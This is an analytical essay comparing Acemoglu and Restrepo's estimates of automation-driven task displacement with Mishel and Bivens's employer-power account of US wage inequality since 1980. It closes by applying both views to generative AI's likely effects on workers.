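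On its own, displacement explains about two thirds of the variation in wage growth across groups. With other variables in the regression, the estimates mostly fall between 50 and 70 percent. The share explained is the coefficient $\beta$ times the covariance between displacement and wage growth, divided by the variance of wage growth:

$\text{share explained} = \beta \times \frac{\text{Cov}(\text{displacement}_g, \Delta \ln w_g)}{\text{Var}(\Delta \ln w_g)}$

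If displacement is the only variable, this is the ordinary $R^2$. Otherwise it can fall below zero or exceed 100 percent, as it does in some of the regressions for women. The statistic describes how closely differences in displacement track differences in average wage growth among the 500 groups. It does not mean that wage inequality would have grown 50 to 70 percent less without automation. In a news story on Robohub, Acemoglu applied the figure only to "between group inequality."

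The most important result for the education explanation comes from including education and displacement in the same regression. Education categories alone explain 55 percent of the variation in wage growth, but only 8 to 17 percent once displacement is included. In a version that also allows for changes in each group's labor supply, adding displacement reduces the estimated wage gain of workers with postgraduate degrees relative to high-school graduates from 50 log points to 3 or 14, depending on the displacement measure. Much of what looks like a growing reward for education could therefore be the effect of less-educated workers losing their tasks.

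Changes in labor supply, one of the two factors in the race model, have almost no effect on wages in these regressions. Katz's account of slowing college completion could still be right, because groups this finely divided are close substitutes for one another. A larger supply of one group, such as 40-year-old graduates, may therefore lower the wages of all graduates, not just their own.

Acemoglu and Restrepo also checked whether the groups that lost many tasks after 1980 were already falling behind. They found no significant link between later displacement and wage changes from 1950 to 1980. This makes it unlikely that the groups with high displacement were simply those already in long-term decline, though it does not show how much automation there was before 1980.

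### Where the result holds and where it weakens

Acemoglu and Restrepo still found a negative link when they replaced their list of routine jobs with alternatives, including lists of occupations suited to robots or software. With the main controls, the coefficient ranged from −0.85 to −1.87. The link also holds when they drop commodity industries, exclude industries where the labor share rose, or look only at native-born workers, and when they control for unions and market power.

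Acemoglu and Restrepo also estimate the effect separately for 1980–2000 and 2000–2016. With the main controls, each allowed to have a different effect in each period, the coefficient is −1.36 for the first period and −1.22 for the second. Displacement explains 27 percent of the variation in the first period and 55 percent in the second. There was probably less change across groups to explain in the second period, because the college premium had nearly stopped growing. But groups that lost more tasks continued to fall behind in wages, which bears directly on Mishel's finding that there is no basis for the automation explanation from the mid-1990s on.

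The two-period result is weaker if the controls must have the same effect in both periods. With the full set of controls, the coefficient then shrinks to −0.61 and displacement explains 21 percent of the variation. The standard error is 0.35, so the estimate is less than two standard errors from zero and hard to distinguish from no effect. When the regression includes each group's 1980 wage, to allow for technology that favored well-paid workers regardless of education, displacement explains 41 to 48 percent of the variation over the whole period, below the headline range.

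The most demanding controls are a group's exposure to industries with falling labor shares and its general specialization in routine jobs. They account for the possibility that a group did badly because it worked in struggling industries or because routine work paid less everywhere. With both controls in place, displacement matters only if routine workers did especially badly in the industries that automated. This is close to an ideal test, but its result depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor within an industry, which is not known precisely. If the elasticity is 0.8, the coefficient on automation-driven displacement is −2.70 and clearly significant. If it is 1.2, some of the fall in labor shares comes from firms responding to wages that rose relative to the cost of capital, and the coefficient is −0.99 with a standard error of 0.58.

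The coefficients for men and women are almost the same without controls, at −1.56 and −1.62, but with the main controls they are −0.79 and −3.86. Losing a tenth of a group's tasks is then associated with a relative wage loss of about 8 log points for men and 39 for women, so the average coefficient of −1.36 describes neither group well. The model does not obviously explain a gap this large.

The regional comparison gives the strongest reason to doubt that the national coefficient measures a causal effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared members of the same group in different parts of the country, and the coefficients were much smaller once they removed each group's national wage trend. Some shrinkage is to be expected, because a machinist who loses work in Ohio can look for a job in Indiana, which spreads the loss across regions and makes it part of the national trend. But that trend also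 includes everything else that happened to machinists nationwide, so removing it takes out those other influences along with the effect of displacement. The regional results support a negative effect of displacement but do not confirm its national size.

### Ripple effects

The regressions treat each group's losses as if they stayed within the group. In practice, displaced factory workers apply for jobs as drivers or warehouse workers and push down wages there, so people who lost no tasks to machines also lose pay. These ripple effects, as Acemoglu and Restrepo call them, tend to reduce inequality between groups, because the displaced group recovers some work and its competitors share the wage losses.

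To estimate these ripple effects, Acemoglu and Restrepo use a propagation matrix, a grid whose entries give the effect of one group's displacement on another's wage. A grid for 500 groups has 250,000 entries, too many to estimate separately, so they assume that two groups compete more strongly the more alike they were in occupation, industry, education and age. They set $\lambda$ at 0.5, which means that without ripple effects, a group that lost 1 percent of its tasks would see its relative wage fall by 2 percent. With ripple effects, the estimated fall from the group's own displacement is 0.88 percent, less than half as much.

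They then calculate what automation alone would have done to the economy, including the effects on industry size and total output:

| Outcome | Before ripple effects | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wage-structure changes explained | 93% | 47% |
| Rise in the college premium | 38% | 21% |
| Rise in the postgraduate premium | 44% | 22% |
| Real wages of men without a high-school diploma | −15.1% | −8.4% |

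The model's 21 percent rise in the college premium is about 80 percent of the actual increase. The 47 percent figure is the better one to quote for automation's contribution to the wage structure, since it allows for competition between groups. It ranges from 39 to 54 percent under other assumptions. The model explains almost none of the narrowing of the gap between men and women. Its 8.4 percent wage loss for men without a high-school diploma is about a third of the 25 percent drop in weekly earnings that Autor reports for full-time workers in that group, though the two measures differ somewhat.

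How much ripple effects reduce inequality depends on which jobs displaced workers can move to. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) argues that automation often hits occupations that are close substitutes for one another, so the jobs a displaced worker could most easily move to are disappearing too. In that case, a model with a single average rate of substitution overstates how much moving helps. The propagation matrix partly addresses this problem by letting similar groups compete more strongly, but its measures of similarity are rough.

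### Large wage effects and small productivity gains

In the same calculation, automation raised total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labor and capital) by only 3.4 percent over the whole period, or less than 0.1 percent a year. The gain from automating a task is its cost times the proportion the machine saves. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume average savings of 30 percent, and machines took over tasks that made up roughly 10 percent of production, so the gain is about 3 percent. A cashier replaced by a self-checkout machine loses the whole task even if the machine is only slightly cheaper.

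A wave of automation can therefore be large enough to affect wages without producing fast productivity growth, which answers the simplest form of Mishel and Bivens's objection. Even if machines save 50 percent, the productivity gain rises only to 5.7 percent, which is still small over 36 years.

In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) argue that the productivity gain from automation was still smaller. A worker earns a rent when a job pays more than the worker could get elsewhere, for example because of a union contract or licensing rules. Employers have an extra reason to automate such jobs, even when the worker's next-best job produces less for the economy. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the resulting inefficiency canceled 60 to 90 percent of the savings from automation, leaving a productivity gain of 0.3 to 1.3 percent between 1980 and 2016. They attribute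 52 percent of the rise in between-group inequality to automation, including 10 percentage points from lost rents.

Other parts of Mishel and Bivens's objection still hold. Slow productivity growth is as compatible with very little automation as with a lot of mediocre automation, so it can't support the case for displacement. The 30 percent saving is an assumption, not an estimate from the wage data. The model also implies that capital per unit of output rose by 38 percent, which makes the slowdown in equipment and software investment after 2002 harder to dismiss than the slowdown in productivity.

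The estimate also doesn't settle whether automation sped up after 1980, because it compares groups with one another rather than with earlier years. Acemoglu and Restrepo examined that question in their 2019 comparison of automation and new tasks. The 2022 estimate leaves new tasks out. When Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) added a measure of them for the same 500 groups in *Tasks at work*, automation and new tasks together accounted for 67 to 84 percent of the changes in the wage structure. Relative wages fell by 12 percent for a group that lost 10 percent of its tasks and rose by 8.5 percent for one that gained 10 percent in new tasks.

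## Automation or employer power as the cause of inequality

Mishel attributes inequality to employers gaining power over workers after 1979, with help from government policy. In *Identifying the policy levers generating wage suppression and wage inequality*, Mishel and Bivens (2021) try to quantify each part of this explanation. The paper came out in May 2021, a month before Acemoglu and Restrepo first circulated their estimate of task displacement as a working paper. Mishel and Bivens's argument against automation as the cause therefore addresses older research, mainly on the education race and job polarization.

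### The policies behind slow wage growth

Mishel and Bivens start from the gap between productivity and median pay. Between 1979 and 2017, net productivity (output per hour after subtracting depreciation) grew by 56 percent, while the median worker's hourly compensation (wages plus benefits) grew by 13 percent, leaving a gap of 43 percentage points. They then estimate how much each policy or business practice lowered median pay, mostly using other economists' research, and add up the results. The last column shows each effect as a share of the 43-point gap.

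| Factor | How it lowers pay | Effect on median pay | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess unemployment | Workers with few other offers can't press for raises | 10.0% | 23% |
| Union decline | Fewer workers bargain together, and other employers have less need to match union pay | 7.9% | 18% |
| Globalization | Imports put workers without degrees in competition for the remaining jobs | 5.6% | 13% |
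| Dominant buyers | Big customers such as Walmart squeeze suppliers, who hold down wages | 3.4% | 8% |
| Outsourcing | Companies move jobs to contractors that pay less | 2.25% | 5% |
| Noncompete agreements | Workers can't leave for a competitor | 2.25% | 5% |
| Misclassification | Employers treat employees as independent contractors | 1.0% | 2% |
| Weaker overtime rules | Fewer salaried workers qualify for overtime pay | 0.3% | 1% |

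The first three factors explain 55 percent of the gap, and all eight explain 76 percent. Mishel and Bivens had too little evidence to estimate the effects of several others, including wage theft and forced arbitration.

Unemployment is the largest item. Mishel and Bivens argue that the Federal Reserve put too much weight on inflation after 1979 and too little on jobs. Unemployment averaged 6.3 percent over the period, and they assume that the economy could have sustained 5.5 percent without rising inflation. On the lowest estimate they use, each extra point of unemployment slows real wage growth at the median by 0.4 points a year. Over 38 years, the loss is

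$0.8 \times 0.4 \times 38 \approx 12.2$

percent. They reduce this to 10.0 percent because wages have responded less to unemployment since 2008. Adding up the years like this makes sense only if workers never win back the pay they lose in a bad year. The result also depends heavily on the 5.5 percent target. If the economy could have sustained 5.0 percent, the loss is 18.3 percent, so half a point on a number that economists measure badly changes the estimate by almost a fifth of the whole gap.

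The 5.6 percent figure for globalization comes from a 2013 calculation by Bivens. Autor's research with David Dorn and Gordon Hanson implies the same loss. They found that wages fell by 0.7 percent for every $1,000 of imports per worker from low-wage countries, and those imports had reached about $8,000 per worker by 2016. But Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared local labor markets, and Mishel and Bivens criticized the robot study for inferring a national loss from a local comparison. The 5.6 percent is also the effect of trade, not of trade policy. Mishel and Bivens say that cheaper transport and communications would probably have held down most workers' wages anyway, so only part of the effect can be the result of policy choices.

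The estimates for the smaller items are much less reliable. For outsourcing, Mishel and Bivens suppose that 15 percent of jobs moved to contractors paying 15 percent less, which gives an effect of 2.25 percent. They call this "speculative". For noncompetes, they use Oregon's 2008 ban for low-wage workers, after which pay rose by 4 to 5 percent in two groups of occupations near the median. They then assume that noncompetes have become twice as common since 1979, although nobody has a historical series. The estimate for dominant buyers covers only publicly owned companies outside finance, and it probably overlaps with the one for outsourcing.

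Mishel and Bivens set automation's contribution to the sum at zero, based on judgment rather than an estimate. They reason that investment, occupational change and growth in demand for graduates all slowed after the mid-1990s, so automation cannot have held down median pay after 1995. They doubt it had any effect from 1979 to 1995 but give no figure for those years, yet their summary table shows zero for the whole period from 1979. Their method could not have detected an effect of automation, and the unexplained 24 percent could include one.

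The sum also mixes units, which understates their case. The 43 points are percentages of 1979 pay, while the 10 percent for unemployment, for example, is a percentage of 2017 pay. Median pay in 2017 would have had to be 38 percent higher (1.56 divided by 1.13) to keep up with productivity. The eight factors add up to 86 percent of that gap instead of 76 percent, but the inputs are so rough that the difference doesn't matter much.

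### Median pay and the wage structure

This 76 percent and Acemoglu and Restrepo's 50 to 70 percent are percentages of different things, so they can't be directly compared or added together. Mishel and Bivens ask why the median worker's pay fell behind the economy's output per hour, some of which went to shareholders and the top 1 percent, while Acemoglu and Restrepo ask why average wages grew faster in some demographic groups than in others.

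In a hypothetical economy, equal numbers of machinists, teachers and nurses all earn $20 an hour. If productivity rises and employers keep the whole gain, median pay falls behind productivity but the wage structure doesn't change. If productivity is flat while machinists' pay falls to $18 and nurses' pay rises to $22, the wage structure changes but the median stays at $20, keeping pace with productivity. Employer power could fully explain the first change and automation the second, and both could happen in the same country at the same time. In *The Productivity-Median Compensation Gap in the United States*, the journal version of their work, Mishel and Bivens (2021) describe employers as gaining power over white-collar and blue-collar workers alike, which is closer to the first case.

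The 90/50 and 50/10 gaps allow a comparison that is closer to fair. For unions and the minimum wage, Mishel and Bivens rely on a model by Nicole Fortin, Thomas Lemieux and Neil Lloyd (2021) that includes spillovers, which are effects on workers a policy does not directly cover. For example, a non-union employer may match union wages to keep its staff or to keep the union out. An employer that must raise its lowest wage may also raise pay for workers who earn slightly more.

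In this model, union decline accounts for 7.7 of the 23.2 log points by which the 90/50 gap grew between 1979 and 2017, or about a third. The effect is much larger for men (37 percent of the growth) than for women (13 percent), because 31.5 percent of men were in unions in 1979, compared with 18.8 percent of women. The fall in the real minimum wage more than explains the 9.1 log point growth in the 50/10 gap, which would otherwise have shrunk by 4.7 log points. Nearly all of this happened before 1988.

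These are Mishel's strongest numbers on wage inequality itself. The minimum wage fits the sudden widening at the bottom in the 1980s far better than any theory of automation does. The cause of the widening in the upper half is less settled. Mishel and Bivens's lower-bound figures for unemployment imply about another 3 log points of growth in the 90/50 gap, and their figure for trade would add nearly 6 if imports had no effect on the 90th percentile. Together with unions, these would account for about 16 or 17 of the 23.2 log points of growth. The three factors can therefore explain most of the growth in the upper gap without automation, but only if one accepts the trade figure in full and ignores any overlap among them.

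### Inequality outside the 2022 estimate

Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that their 2022 estimate, which leaves out inequality within groups, also misses much of the wage growth at the top.

Counting inequality within groups lowers the share of the increase that automation explains, as a rough calculation shows. In their later work, Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 52 percent of the increase in between-group inequality since 1980 to automation. If 40 percent of the total increase was between groups, as the Economic Policy Institute's figure implies, automation explains about 21 percent of the total ($0.52 \times 0.40$). The between-group share is probably larger than that, because the institute's figure separates workers only by education, while Acemoglu and Restrepo also separate them by age, sex, race and birthplace. If it were 60 percent, automation would explain 31 percent. At 31 percent,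 automation would still be a major cause of inequality, but a much smaller one than a casual reader might infer from the 52 percent figure.

Mishel and Bivens also have trouble explaining pay in the top 1 percent, and they do not directly estimate what drove it. They argue that money withheld from ordinary workers became available to executives and financiers, whose pay reflects rents rather than productivity. This may be right, but it only shows where the money could have come from, and does not explain why so much of it went to them.

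### Lost tasks and lost bargaining power

Acemoglu and Restrepo infer lost tasks from falling labor shares, but a labor share can fall without any automation. Suppose a car plant pays $30 an hour under a union contract. The union weakens and the wage drops to $24, but the same workers keep making the same cars with the same machines. The plant's labor share falls by 20 percent. Anyone who took every such fall as a sign of automation would wrongly conclude that machines had replaced workers.

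The "automation-driven" version of their measure reduces this problem because it uses only the part of the fall in the labor share that can be predicted from the use of robots, machinery and software. But the industries that bought the most robots, such as car manufacturing, also had strong unions. If unions weakened most where robots spread fastest, the predicted fall includes some of the effect of weaker unions.

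Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers argued in 2020, before the task displacement estimate appeared, that workers' loss of power explains the decline in the labor share. Mishel and Bivens add that workers' share of corporate income fell from 82.4 percent in 2000 to about 75.5 percent in 2016, then rose to 77.3 percent by 2019 as unemployment fell from 4.9 to 3.7 percent. Companies did not remove their robots in those three years, so a retreat from automation doesn't explain the rise. The labor share often recovers late in an economic expansion, so the rise doesn't prove much about the long decline, but it shows that bargaining conditions can move the labor share by a meaningful amount.

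Employment helps distinguish the two explanations. If a weaker union simply lets an employer pay less, the employer has a reason to hire more workers. If machines take over tasks, wages and employment should fall together. They did in the 2022 data, so task displacement passes the test that Mishel and his co-authors used against job polarization. However, excess unemployment also lowers both wages and employment, and so does an employer with enough power to cut pay and accept that some workers will leave.

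Acemoglu and Restrepo also tested the union explanation and still found a link between displacement and wages. Their control measures each group's exposure to industries where union membership fell. It accounts for a machinist whose own industry lost its unions, but it may miss a warehouse worker whose industry never had many unions and whose employer used to pay more because a unionized car plant nearby did. Mishel and Bivens cite research estimating that if union membership had stayed at its 1979 level, non-union men in the private sector would have earned 5 percent more in 2013, and those without a college education 8 percent more. Men without a degree also lost the most tasks, so a control that misses these wage losses probably makes automation look more important than it was.

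Controlling for union decline creates a bias in the other direction, because automation eliminated some union jobs and the control removes that part of automation's effect. This bias is probably the smaller problem. Mishel and Bivens cite an estimate that the loss of manufacturing jobs, from all causes, explains only 15 to 20 percent of union decline, and unions also declined in construction, hotels and supermarkets.

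About 40 percent of the union decline between 1979 and 2017 took place by 1984, and the minimum wage lost most of its value in the 1980s. Since Acemoglu and Restrepo's industry data begin in 1987, some of the wage losses they associate with automation may have come from these earlier changes. The earlier changes are less able to explain the link they find between displacement and wages after 2000, since most of the decline in unions and the minimum wage had already happened by then.

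### Automating well-paid jobs

Acemoglu and Restrepo's later work on rents brings the two accounts closer together. Suppose a union job pays $30 an hour, the worker could earn $20 elsewhere, and a machine can do the same work for $25. The employer saves $5 an hour by buying the machine, but would not have bought it if the job had paid $20. The worker loses $10 an hour, and the economy loses $5 because it spends $25 on a machine to free up labor worth only $20 elsewhere.

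Automation can therefore hurt a group both by reducing overall demand for its work and by eliminating the jobs that paid its members unusually well. These lost rents make up about 10 of the 52 percentage points that Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute to automation.

Some of the same losses could therefore appear in both accounts. When a factory replaces its union workers with machines, Acemoglu and Restrepo count the lost union premium as an effect of automation, while in Fortin, Lemieux and Lloyd's model it may count as an effect of union decline. Mishel sees strong unions as protecting workers' pay, but in the rent model they both raise pay and give employers a reason to automate, especially the highest-paid jobs. Employers can also eliminate a union premium without automating, and the rent estimate doesn't show how often they did.

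Acemoglu and Restrepo also find that automation narrowed wage differences within the groups most exposed to it, because it removed some of their best-paid jobs. This makes automation a weaker explanation for inequality in general. Where inequality grew within these groups, something else must have more than offset automation's narrowing effect.

### Competition for workers after 2020

Economists call an employer's power to set wages monopsony power. They measure it by asking how many workers leave, or fail to join, when a company pays less. If the elasticity of labor supply to the company is $\varepsilon$, a 1 percent pay cut eventually costs it $\varepsilon$ percent of its workforce. In the standard model, the most profitable wage is

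$w = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} \times \text{the value of what the last worker hired adds to output}$

Workers receive 80 percent of the value of what they add when the elasticity is 4, and half when it is 1. These shares match the range in the research Mishel and Bivens cite, in which employers hold wages 20 to 50 percent below that value. If the elasticity rose from 2 to 3, workers' share would rise from 67 to 75 percent, a raise of 12.5 percent with no change in technology.

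Whether employers' power has grown is less clear. Mishel and Bivens cite two studies that find an increase since the late 1990s and another that finds stability between 2003 and 2012. They therefore argue that employers always had this power, and that unions, minimum wages and low unemployment used to restrain it.

In *The Unexpected Compression* (2023), David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew studied the years after 2020. Low-wage workers got large raises as employers struggled to fill jobs, and the raises were larger in states with tighter labor markets. Young workers without a college education also became more likely to leave low-paying employers, and those who changed jobs gained the most. In the formula, $\varepsilon$ rose. Autor, Dube and McGrew concluded that stronger competition for workers had reduced employers' power in the low-wage labor market.

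This is good evidence for part of Mishel's account, from one of the economists he has argued with for years. A tight labor market raised pay at the bottom within a few years, without a surge in the number of graduates or a decline in automation. But most of the improvement was in the bottom half of the wage distribution. The 90/50 gap only stopped growing, so the episode is less informative about the part of inequality that grew for four decades.

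### The dispute over AI

Both sides have applied these positions to artificial intelligence. Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute argued in 2024 that technology threatens workers mainly when they lack bargaining power. They therefore thought the best AI policy for workers was to increase that power through low unemployment, unions and better labor standards, much as Mishel and Bivens had recommended in 2021.

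Autor was more hopeful about the technology itself. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024), he argued that AI could let people with less formal training do some of the work now reserved for doctors, lawyers and other highly paid experts. That would reverse the pattern he had described for earlier computers. He presented this as a possibility, not a forecast, and said it depends on how people design and use AI.

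Acemoglu was more skeptical. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he predicted that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. He expected it to increase inequality less than earlier automation had, because its effects would spread more evenly across demographic groups. He also expected capital's share of income to rise. His productivity figure relied on early estimates of which tasks AI could do and how much money it would save, and AI has improved a lot since then.

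The 2022 method would need substantial changes before anyone could apply it to AI. It assumes that machines take over only routine tasks, which was reasonable when a programmer had to write down every step. Generative AI learns from examples instead, so it can draft a contract or write software. A displacement measure built on routine jobs would predict large losses for clerks and machine operators and almost none for lawyers and programmers. That prediction fits poorly with José Azar and his co-authors' findings on recent pay growth in occupations exposed to generative AI.

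Mishel's explanation needs less revision because it doesn't depend on which tasks machines can do. For the same reason, it doesn't help much in predicting which workers AI will affect first. It does suggest that some white-collar workers could be in a weak position if employers start to replace them, since few belong to unions and many have signed noncompete agreements.
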